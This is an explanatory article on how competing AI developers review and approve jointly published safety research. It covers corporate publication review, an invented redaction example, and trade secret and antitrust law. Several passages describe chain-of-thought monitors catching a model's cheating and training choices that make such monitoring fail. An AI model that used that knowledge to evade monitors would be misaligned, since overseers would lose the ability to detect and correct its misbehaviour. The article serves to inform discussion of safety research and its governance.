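# How rival AI developers approve safety research they publish together

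## What is joint safety research, and what has to be cleared?

Joint safety research is safety work that two or more competing AI developers carry out and publish together. The developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, namely OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and a few others such as Meta. Their safety researchers study, for instance, whether a model deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon. Most of that work stays within one company, but researchers at rival companies have written papers together since at least 2017. More recently, two companies have tested each other's models, and four have let the same outside evaluator (an independent organisation that tests models or assesses risk) examine models they use internally.

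All of this needs clearance, meaning the approvals a piece of research needs before people outside the company may see it. For a paper from a single company, clearance is mostly publication review, the company's internal check of a draft before release. Joint work is harder to clear because each company reviews the draft under its own rules, and one may want to cut a sentence that another is willing to print. A co-author at a rival company is also a person outside the company, so strictly speaking, clearance begins with the first shared draft. A researcher at Google DeepMind who emails a half-finished results section to a collaborator at OpenAI has shown it to a competitor, perhaps months before the public sees anything.

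Most of what reviewers have to clear is information that the company has not made public. For example, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study by an outside evaluator, the participating companies supplied information on what their best internal models could do, how staff used and monitored those models, and how fast progress was going. Other material is sensitive because someone could misuse it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, lists four kinds: the test results, the test questions, the techniques that draw a dangerous ability out of a model, and any model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous in order to study it. A reviewer may therefore cut a passage because a rival could profit from it or because a criminal could misuse it, and readers outside the company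 cannot tell which reason applied.

### Who writes, and who can stop publication

Companies have published together in three forms, and the power to block publication sits in a different place in each.

In a cross-evaluation, each company runs its own tests on the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 and chose parallel publication, in which each company releases a separate report at the same time. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude models, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the report on Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models. Each company controls the text of its own report and can decide not to release it. Whether it can also stop the other company's report depends on what the two agreed beforehand. Whatever they agreed, the tested company has some leverage because the tester needs its help. In 2025, both companies relaxed some model-external safeguards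 (filters and blocks around a model, rather than behaviour it learned in training) so that the tests could run. Each also knew that the other was about to publish findings about it, which probably encouraged restraint on both sides, though this is inferred from the arrangement.

A co-authored paper is a single text with authors from several companies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), for example, has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and includes a footnote stating that the views are the individual authors' own. Such a disclaimer makes clear that the employers do not necessarily endorse the paper, but not whether they had to approve it, since an employer can disown a view and still have reviewed the draft closely. If a company refuses permission, its employees cannot sign, but the remaining authors may be able to publish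 without them. They usually can if it is a position paper, which argues for a view or a research programme and need not report new experiments, but not if the paper is built on the refusing company's private data.

When an outside evaluator runs a study of several companies, the evaluator writes the report. The companies in METR's 2026 study could withhold their own non-public facts, or leave silently before approving any, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. Under the new terms, a company can no longer stop a report, though it can still limit the evidence about itself.

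### How a safety finding can help a rival

Safety results often contain capability insight, which is knowledge of how to make models more powerful or cheaper. This gives a company a reason to withhold them, even though its competitors' accidents hurt everyone.

Suppose a company wants its model to be cheaper to run. The model reasons in writing before it answers (this text is its chain of thought), and every extra word costs money, so during training the company slightly reduces the model's reward for each one, and the reasoning gets shorter. The safety team then has a second AI system check the reasoning for signs of cheating, and finds that it catches six cases in ten, down from nine. This is worth publishing because other companies may be about to make the same change. A paper that said only that one company's model had become harder to monitor would give them nothing to act on, so it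 has to include the cause, which tells every competitor that the company penalises length. If the paper also gives the model's test scores before and after the change, competitors learn how much performance the company gave up for the saving.

The example is invented, but monitorability, or how well a model's misbehaviour can be detected by reading its chain of thought, does seem to depend on choices made in training. Korbak and colleagues list several that might damage it. Developers might scale up training that rewards only the correctness of the final answer, which gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning in readable English. They might reward or punish the reasoning text directly, to make it shorter or more presentable. Or they might adopt designs in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of text. A developer might also try any of these to build a better product, so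 reporting how one affected monitorability reveals that the developer tried it.

OpenAI has published a study of this kind about its own models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates: how often it flags a behaviour that is present, and how often it correctly raises no flag when the behaviour is absent. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both scores 0.81, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The study found that more reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not materially lower the score at the scale tested. It also found that a developer could often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get the same abilities with reasoning that is easier to monitor, although the smaller model costs more to run. This is useful safety advice, but it also describes how model size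 trades against reasoning time, which a competitor would want to know when planning its computing budget. OpenAI was evidently willing to release the finding in that general form.

Other developers' secrecy also limited the same study. Guan and colleagues left out the newer Gemini and Claude models because outside users see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

Shevlane and colleagues point out that sharing test results before a model's release could do harm even when no technique leaks, because the results could alert rivals to a coming product and tempt them to rush their own. Scores on dangerous abilities are a particular problem because they tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a competitor that sees them may learn that it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. They sketch a policy for reporting between developers that is meant to avoid this. A developer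 would promptly tell the others about unexpected alignment problems (cases where a model pursues something its makers did not intend), with only a high-level overview of how it trained the model. For dangerous abilities, it would report only that a model had crossed some threshold, set high enough to hide the detail, and would wait until deployment to share more.

Under an exception in the policy, the developer should share more about the training if a certain class of training methods is causing the problem and the extra detail is absolutely necessary. This does not remove the difficulty in the invented example. Other developers often need the detail most when it is also worth most to them commercially, and somebody at the company still has to decide which matters more.

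### Why companies publish together anyway

Rival developers do joint safety research partly to widen testing, since a company's own tests reflect what its staff thought to worry about. OpenAI says one purpose of the 2025 exercise was to surface gaps "that might otherwise be missed". It also reports that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, went beyond the areas OpenAI prioritises internally.

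Credibility is another motive, and the case for it is older. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that outsiders often can't easily check whether a developer lives up to its stated principles. One question it aims to help answer is how a company can verify that its competitors follow good practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". If each company could see that the others were being careful, each would feel less pressure to be careless. A rival's account of a company's practices is also more convincing than the company's own, because the rival has no obvious reason to flatter it.

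This argument seems to conflict with the warning from Shevlane and colleagues that sharing results may increase the pressure to cut corners. Both arguments are about incentives, and both could be right about different kinds of information. Evidence that a rival is testing thoroughly should reassure a company, but evidence that the rival has a much stronger model coming should alarm it. This is consistent with Shevlane and colleagues preferring to share alignment results over capability results, and it gives companies a good reason, as well as a selfish one, to remove capability information from joint work.

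Companies also want shared standards, since results are hard to compare when each developer tests differently. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic presented the 2025 exercise as a way to help alignment evaluation mature and to establish best practices. These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, and good publicity is presumably another. OpenAI said more than once in its report that its newly released GPT-5 had improved on the models Anthropic tested.

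### Joint papers before 2025

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google DeepMind) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes a method for using human judgements to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write a good scoring rule. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns from these choices to predict a reward for the system's behaviour. If it gives the clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). When clip 1's total is one point higher, this probability is about 73%. The system trains to maximise the predicted reward while people continue to compare new clips. With about an hour of human time, a simulated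 robot learned to do a backflip.

The paper has six authors. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown listed a Gmail address but no employer. They presented the work partly as a response to concern about systems whose objectives do not match human values, and they published the full method, including the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The technique grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became a standard stage in turning language models into chatbots. In hindsight, this early joint safety research revealed a lot about how to make models more capable, and it is hard to imagine two rivals publishing its equivalent together now.

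The two later papers disclosed much less. Brundage and colleagues published their report in April 2020, a year after a workshop on the subject. It has 59 authors from 30 institutions, most of them universities and research institutes. Ten authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, five list Google (one Google Brain, four Google Research), one lists Intel and none lists DeepMind. The report recommends ways of checking developers' claims, such as outside audits and sharing AI incidents, and has an appendix on cooperation and antitrust law. According to a footnote, being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of everything in the report, except for the five lead authors. With so many authors, a disclaimer like this was probably the only way to get the report published.

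Shevlane and colleagues followed with a paper in May 2023. Of its 21 authors, ten were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and the rest at universities and independent institutes. The paper is mostly argument and recommendations. The closest it comes to company news is a short description of a Google DeepMind project in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The author list does not show what each employer asked to read or change, but it seems likely that all three companies found a text of this kind easy to approve.

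Some people signed more than one paper, under different employers. Jack Clark signed as an OpenAI employee in 2020 and as an Anthropic employee in 2023. Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, by the time of the 2023 paper. Elizabeth Barnes was at OpenAI in 2020 and at METR when she signed the 2025 chain-of-thought paper. The early joint papers probably depended a lot on a small circle of people who already knew one another.

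Meanwhile their employers had become direct commercial rivals. In 2017 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was selling a chatbot. By August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic released their tests of each other's models, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic did so because OpenAI programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

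The clearest sign of the change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a safety question because a company whose AI improves itself quickly may outpace its own precautions, but the evidence needed to answer it comes close to describing how to do AI research faster. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

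## How does a draft pass through several companies' reviews?

Each company involved puts a joint draft through the same internal checks as its other papers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both faced public complaints about those checks, mostly from former employees or people who spoke to newspapers anonymously. The companies have defended themselves in general terms and said little about the procedure.

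### Google DeepMind's stricter rules

Google was already checking papers for more than scientific quality in December 2020, when Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters on a "sensitive topics" review of its scientists' work. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, spoke of "a serious problem of censorship", although Google promised its scientists "substantial" freedom on its website. Timnit Gebru, the team's other leader, had just left. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters could not determine whether her paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

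In 2023 Google merged DeepMind, which it already owned, with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged organisation had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Berkowitz's summary of the report in *Shifting Tides*, "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) may have to wait six months, and researchers have to convince several people that a paper deserves publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* puts the delay at up to six months and adds that some papers are never published.

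Google DeepMind's reviewers apparently look for ideas that a competitor could use and for results that make Gemini look worse than its rivals. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes this to three former scientists. A safety paper that traces a model's fault to its training could easily fail on both grounds.

Two of the stopped papers in the Financial Times report are especially relevant to joint research. One compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and DeepMind allegedly blocked it to avoid looking hostile. (Berkowitz mentions one paper of this kind, while ITdaily mentions several.) If the accounts of both papers are right, a company's review can stop a paper that makes either the company or its rival look bad.

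DeepMind replied that it follows a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws. Under such a policy, also called coordinated disclosure, researchers tell a system's maker about a flaw and allow time to fix it before they publish. This would explain delaying a paper about ChatGPT, but not withholding it permanently. DeepMind also said that the new process tells researchers early on what they will be able to publish, so they waste less effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. According to ITdaily, the company acknowledged that its policy had changed. The details still come from one newspaper's anonymous sources, and the many articles repeating them are not independent confirmation.

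In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported a newer dispute at DeepMind, in which employees were contesting contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says it does not enforce the clauses against people who have left and that new hires now sign different contracts, but researchers want it to rewrite the older ones too. Such clauses could make researchers reluctant to complain openly about blocked papers, which would help explain why the accounts of DeepMind's review are anonymous.

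### Complaints at OpenAI, and Anthropic's redactions

Some of the critics at OpenAI have given their names. Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, left in October 2024 after more than six years, partly to publish more freely. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company was so high-profile, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He is a good witness because he helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies. He also thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, and said that policy research probably needs to move outside industry more often than safety and security research does.

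Brundage wrote only that "for me the constraints have become too much", but others read more into his departure. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took him to mean that OpenAI was policing his publications too harshly, and Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote of "increasingly restrictive limits" on his research. In the statement Meyer quotes, OpenAI wished him well and did not respond to the point about publishing.

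Meyer also recalls an earlier dispute, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked Helen Toner for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was a board member rather than a researcher at OpenAI, so this was not ordinary publication review. But staff who heard about it would have learned that even a mild comparison with other companies could anger Altman.

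Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, was blunter than Brundage. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him on a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work). He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, some reviewers of safety papers were there to protect OpenAI's image and its position in debates over regulation. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial.

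The complaint with the most sources is about economics research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, reportedly described in his farewell message a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also "build the solutions".

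OpenAI denied suppressing research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Both sides could be right, since a team can grow and publish more overall while finding it harder to publish unwelcome results.

These accounts give no typical waiting time at OpenAI. The company's rules for working with outsiders were apparently still unclear to staff in October 2026, when *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by the dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked the company to set them out.

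When Anthropic's reviewers redacted METR's assessment of the company's research, they removed evidence that they thought could speed up other developers. The DeepMind scientists described a similar worry about competitors. But METR wrote the assessment, and the redactions do not show who at Anthropic reviews an employee's own paper or how long that takes. eWeek contrasts OpenAI's alleged caution about job losses with the repeated warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is weak evidence about publication review, because a chief executive can say things in public that a researcher would need permission to publish.

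### What a second company changes

Either company can withhold its data and its employees' names, so a joint paper can contain only what both companies' reviewers accept.

In an invented example, company A has trained a model to reason more briefly, and company B has built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Together they find that the monitor catches less of the cheating by A's model than it did before that training. Their draft has ten items.

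| Item | Content | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why the question matters | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | How much A shortened its model's reasoning (37%) | Objects | Accepts |
| 3 | How the monitor works | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 | The test tasks | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | A chart ranking both companies' models by name | Objects | Objects |
| 6 | Samples of the model's reasoning before and after the change | Accepts | Accepts |
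| 7 | How often the monitor caught cheating before and after | Accepts | Accepts |
| 8 | Results for a model that B has not announced | Accepts | Objects |
| 9 | Limits of the study | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 | Advice to other developers | Accepts | Accepts |

A objects to item 2 because a competitor could copy the setting, and B objects to item 8 because it would reveal a coming product. Both object to the chart in item 5. A's model comes last in it, and B, whose model comes first, does not want to seem to be attacking a partner. Because both object to item 5, the draft loses three of its ten items rather than four. If they had objected to the same two items, it would have lost only two.

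The authors may be able to rescue item 2 by replacing the number with a range. Other developers could still learn roughly how much shortening is dangerous from "between a quarter and a half", without learning A's exact setting. This works only if nothing else in the draft narrows the range, but a reader could count the words in item 6's samples from before and after the change and get close to 37%. So A now needs to trim item 6, which it had already accepted, and B has to review the trimmed version. B may find that the remaining samples no longer show how its monitor failed, and ask for something else in their place.

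For item 8, the authors could call the model "an internal model from one of the two companies". This offers limited protection, because A's staff would know that the model is not theirs and anyone else would have an even chance of guessing correctly. If the study included five companies, an outsider's blind guess would be right only one time in five, though a distinctive test score could still identify the model. B might agree to the unnamed description if the authors also left out the model's scores on well-known tests.

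Some cuts damage the paper much more than others. The paper can easily do without the ranking in item 5, since its warning is about a change in training and not about whose model is better. But if A refuses to give even a range for item 2, and removes the samples because they reveal the same information, the paper can report only that A's model became harder to monitor. It can't say what other developers should avoid, so it can't support the advice in item 10. The paper is then not worth publishing, even though most of the draft has passed both reviews.

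At that point the authors could drop the experiment, keep the argument and write a position paper. This may be one reason why papers with authors from many companies tend to argue for a research programme instead of reporting new results, although an essay is also easier to organise across five employers than an experiment.

Objections are harder to count in practice than in the example because authors who know their reviewers leave things out of the first draft. DeepMind's promise to tell researchers early what they can publish encourages this, though it also saves work. In a joint project, each author also has to guess what the other company's reviewers will refuse, and will probably guess cautiously, since a bad guess wastes a partner's time as well. Findings that nobody writes up never reach a reviewer, so even a record of every review would understate how much the companies held back.

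### Reviewing in parallel or in sequence

The order of the reviews affects how long they take. Suppose company A needs three weeks to review the draft and company B needs five. The authors need one week for each round of edits, and each company needs one week to check the other's changes.

If A reviews the draft first, its review takes three weeks and the edits take one. B's review then takes five weeks and its edits take one, and A needs another week to check B's changes, for a total of eleven weeks. If both companies start at once, the slower review takes five weeks, combining the edits takes one, and both companies check the result in another week, for a total of seven weeks. Either way, a further change would add about two weeks, one to make it and one to check it.

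Parallel review is faster, but it shows B's managers and lawyers confidential details that A could have removed first if the reviews ran in sequence. B's researchers have probably seen these details already, but a few collaborators are easier to trust than a whole chain of reviewers. The two companies may also ask for incompatible changes. For instance, A might want its model left unnamed, while B wants it named so that nobody mistakes it for one of B's. If the reviews ran in sequence, B would at least be objecting to a draft that A had already approved.

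Whether reviews run in parallel or in sequence matters much less when there is a long embargo. If one company held the paper for 26 weeks after the reviews, the total would be 33 weeks with parallel review and 37 in sequence. If the 26 weeks ran from the day the authors submitted the draft, either kind of review would finish within that time, and the publication date would be the same. The other company would also have to wait, however quickly its reviewers had worked.

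Fixed dates cause a similar problem. Suppose that each company independently has an 80% chance of approving a paper in time for a conference deadline. The chance that two companies both make it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. For five companies it is 0.8⁵, about 33%. Real reviews affect one another, since reviewers may hurry when they hear that everyone else has finished, or hold back when they hear that another company has doubts. But adding a company can't speed up the slowest reviewer. A company about to launch a product may also want to choose the date for commercial reasons that it can't explain to its partners.

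### How strict should review be?

Google's history is probably the best argument for strict review. In 2017, eight researchers there published the Transformer design, which OpenAI then used for its GPT models. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the launch of ChatGPT took Google by surprise, and that it declared a "code red" and reorganised to catch up. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Shareholders might reasonably question the original decision to publish it. Companies also have a legal reason for caution, because trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

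Safety is another reason to limit what companies publish. A paper that helps every developer build stronger models may leave them all less time to make those models safe, and a paper that describes an attack may help someone carry it out. Many critics accept part of this argument. Brundage thought limits were reasonable but objected to how far they went in his case. Kwon's memo went further, implying that a company as influential as OpenAI should answer for the consequences of raising a problem as well as for the accuracy of its research. That would be a sensible reason to publish a remedy with a warning, but it could also justify withholding the warning if the company has no remedy yet.

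Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under strict review, researchers across industries would lose access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI tools for science and presumably benefits when others publish. AlphaFold is also an awkward example, because the reported embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, and a tool for biologists helps rivals build chatbots much less than the Transformer did.

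ITdaily quotes one of the newspaper's anonymous sources as saying, "If you’re not allowed to publish, that’s a career killer for a researcher", and DeepMind's publication rules were a direct reason for some people to leave. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so strict review may drive away the people whose work most needs reviewing. Those who leave take what they know with them, quite possibly to a competitor.

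A more serious objection is that selective review misleads readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests and five go badly. If its reviewers approve all five good results but only two of the bad ones, readers see five good results out of seven, or about 71%, when the real figure was 50%. A second company could make this worse by removing bad results of its own, and seeing two rivals' names on the paper might make readers trust it more. eWeek reports a similar worry about the economic research, that governments may decide how to regulate AI without complete information if companies soften or delay negative findings.

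The arguments for strict review are good reasons to remove technical detail but much weaker reasons to remove bad news. In practice, it is hard to allow one and forbid the other, because a reviewer can call a training detail confidential when they are really worried about the headlines it would cause. A partner company is unlikely to find out, since it would have to ask for a full explanation of why the detail is valuable, and the first company may be entitled to keep that secret.

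## What do competition law and trade secret law allow rivals to share?

Trade secret law usually protects a company that won't tell its partner why a training detail is valuable. It also lets the company share the detail with that partner in confidence without losing its rights. Competition law (antitrust law in the US), by contrast, rarely hinders publication, and the legal risk is greatest when rivals privately share information that their customers can't see.

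### How a company keeps or loses a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, set much the same three conditions. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, one training setting shortened the reasoning of company A's model by 37%.

To be a trade secret, the setting must not be generally known in the field or easy to find out. It must also have economic value because it is secret, as it does if a competitor would otherwise need weeks of computing time to find it. A record of settings that failed can qualify too, because it saves a rival from repeating the failures, and many safety findings are of this kind. The setting's owner must also take reasonable measures to protect it, such as limiting which staff can see it and reviewing papers before publication.

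Telling company B does not end the secrecy if B has promised confidentiality. If B then puts the setting into its own product, A can ask a court to stop B and award damages. But A must also follow the agreement. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a US appeals court held that a technology company had lost protection for information it revealed in meetings with business partners. The company had not confirmed in writing within 20 days that the information was confidential, as their agreement required. Researchers at two AI companies who discuss unpublished results on a call could easily make the same mistake.

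The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the right to it. Readers of a published paper have no such duty. Withdrawing the paper does not restore the right, and a rival that has read the paper may use the setting unless a patent covers it. But the owner loses the right only to what the paper reveals, so A could keep its right to the exact figure by publishing only a range.

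Trade secret law allows a rival to discover the same thing independently, but receiving the information in confidence can make independent discovery hard to prove. If A tells B about a setting that shortens a model's reasoning, and B releases a model with shorter reasoning a year later, A may suspect misuse even if B's researchers found the setting on their own. B's lawyers may therefore prefer that A never tell B about it.

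### How competition law treats exchanges between rivals

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without requiring proof of harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. An exchange of information can be evidence of a hidden agreement, or it can do enough harm to be illegal itself. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even exchanging price information is not automatically illegal, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information both matter. The riskiest exchanges involve a specific company's current or future plans, hidden from customers, in an industry with few sellers, and exchanges about unreleased AI models fit that description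 well.

A safety motive offers only limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies can therefore argue that joint testing leads to better products, but not that the public would be safer if they competed less. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

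In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. One meeting between rivals can be enough to break this rule. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice applied a presumption that companies still active in the market use what they have learned from a rival. Article 101(3) permits a restriction that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A 2023 regulation also exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is 25% or less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research is most useful when the partners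 bring complementary skills.

Perhaps the closest European precedent for joint safety research that breaks competition law is a case about diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used technical meetings on exhaust cleaning to agree not to clean better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, which had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted that car makers may cooperate on technology, but found that these companies had broken the law by agreeing not to compete on how well it worked.

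### US joint research law and the missing guidelines

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research ventures some protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to them. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. In return, the government publishes the partners' names and the general aim of the project. The Act does not cover exchanges of price, cost or marketing information that the research doesn't reasonably require.

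Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that notification rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers need to talk quickly and without a formal contract. This argument is persuasive when researchers discover a new flaw, but less so for a cross-evaluation or a co-authored experiment, which companies plan well ahead and could put under a contract.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on competitor collaboration that the two agencies had issued in 2000. They included what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones", where collaboration was unlikely to cause legal trouble. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A project by two AI developers might have qualified, but one that included most of the leading companies probably would not have.

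The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they no longer considered them reliable for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They published no replacement, and Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* reports that they instead encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law. On 23 February 2026 they began asking the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC named information and data sharing as a possible topic. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

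No replacement seems to have followed by late 2026. A company that wants more certainty can ask for a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC, but Just Security says these often take months.

### Published tests, private results and release dates

Publishing test results on released models is the safest thing rivals might do together. Any customer can observe how a released model behaves, so its behaviour is hardly a trade secret, although terms of service may limit what a rival does with the model, as in Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI. The results also help customers choose. The main risk is in what the companies agree to leave out. Dropping one ranking chart because it distracts from the paper's argument is probably harmless, but a standing agreement never to publish unfavourable comparisons would deprive customers of information and be much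 harder to defend.

Exchanging unreleased results in private is riskier than publishing them. Suppose developer A tells rival developer B in March that its next model will launch in May and passes 70% of a hacking test, when A's best released model passes 40%. B now knows roughly how strong A's next product is and when it will arrive, while customers know neither, and B could adjust its own launch in response. A confidentiality agreement can preserve A's trade secret, but it doesn't make the exchange lawful under competition law.

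The companies can reduce the risk by sharing less. A could tell B only that a model has crossed a danger threshold, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed for other reasons, and leave out the score and the date. Or A could give the details to an outside evaluator, or to a few safety researchers at B who have no say in its products. These steps bring the exchange closer to what the safety work needs, though they don't automatically make it lawful.

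Agreeing on release dates carries the most legal risk, because customers wait longer for a product than they would under competition. Just Security warns that even coordinated limits on access to powerful models could resemble a restraint on output, which may be illegal per se. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used joint research on pollution controls to agree on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

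Each company may still delay releasing a model on its own, and under US law rivals may jointly ask the government to impose a delay on all of them. Two rivals may also agree to publish their safety reports on the same day, since neither is selling its report. That reasoning would not apply if the agreement also required each company to hold back a product until the reports were out.

A court may soon have to apply these rules to AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies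 of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. To succeed, the plaintiffs will need to show that the companies actually agreed to slow down, and executives can endorse the same idea in public without making such an agreement.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies already have one formal channel for sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which they share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders don't know whether a member may publish what it learns from another, or who would have to approve publication.

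The agreement has not removed the lawyers' worries. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. US companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, and each company sees only part of the activity. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that, because of antitrust concerns, members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The members share a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so if antitrust concerns can prevent that conversation, they could plausibly prevent one about safety research too.

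### The planned standards body

In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something more ambitious, a standards body. They had discussed it before Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea, which came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

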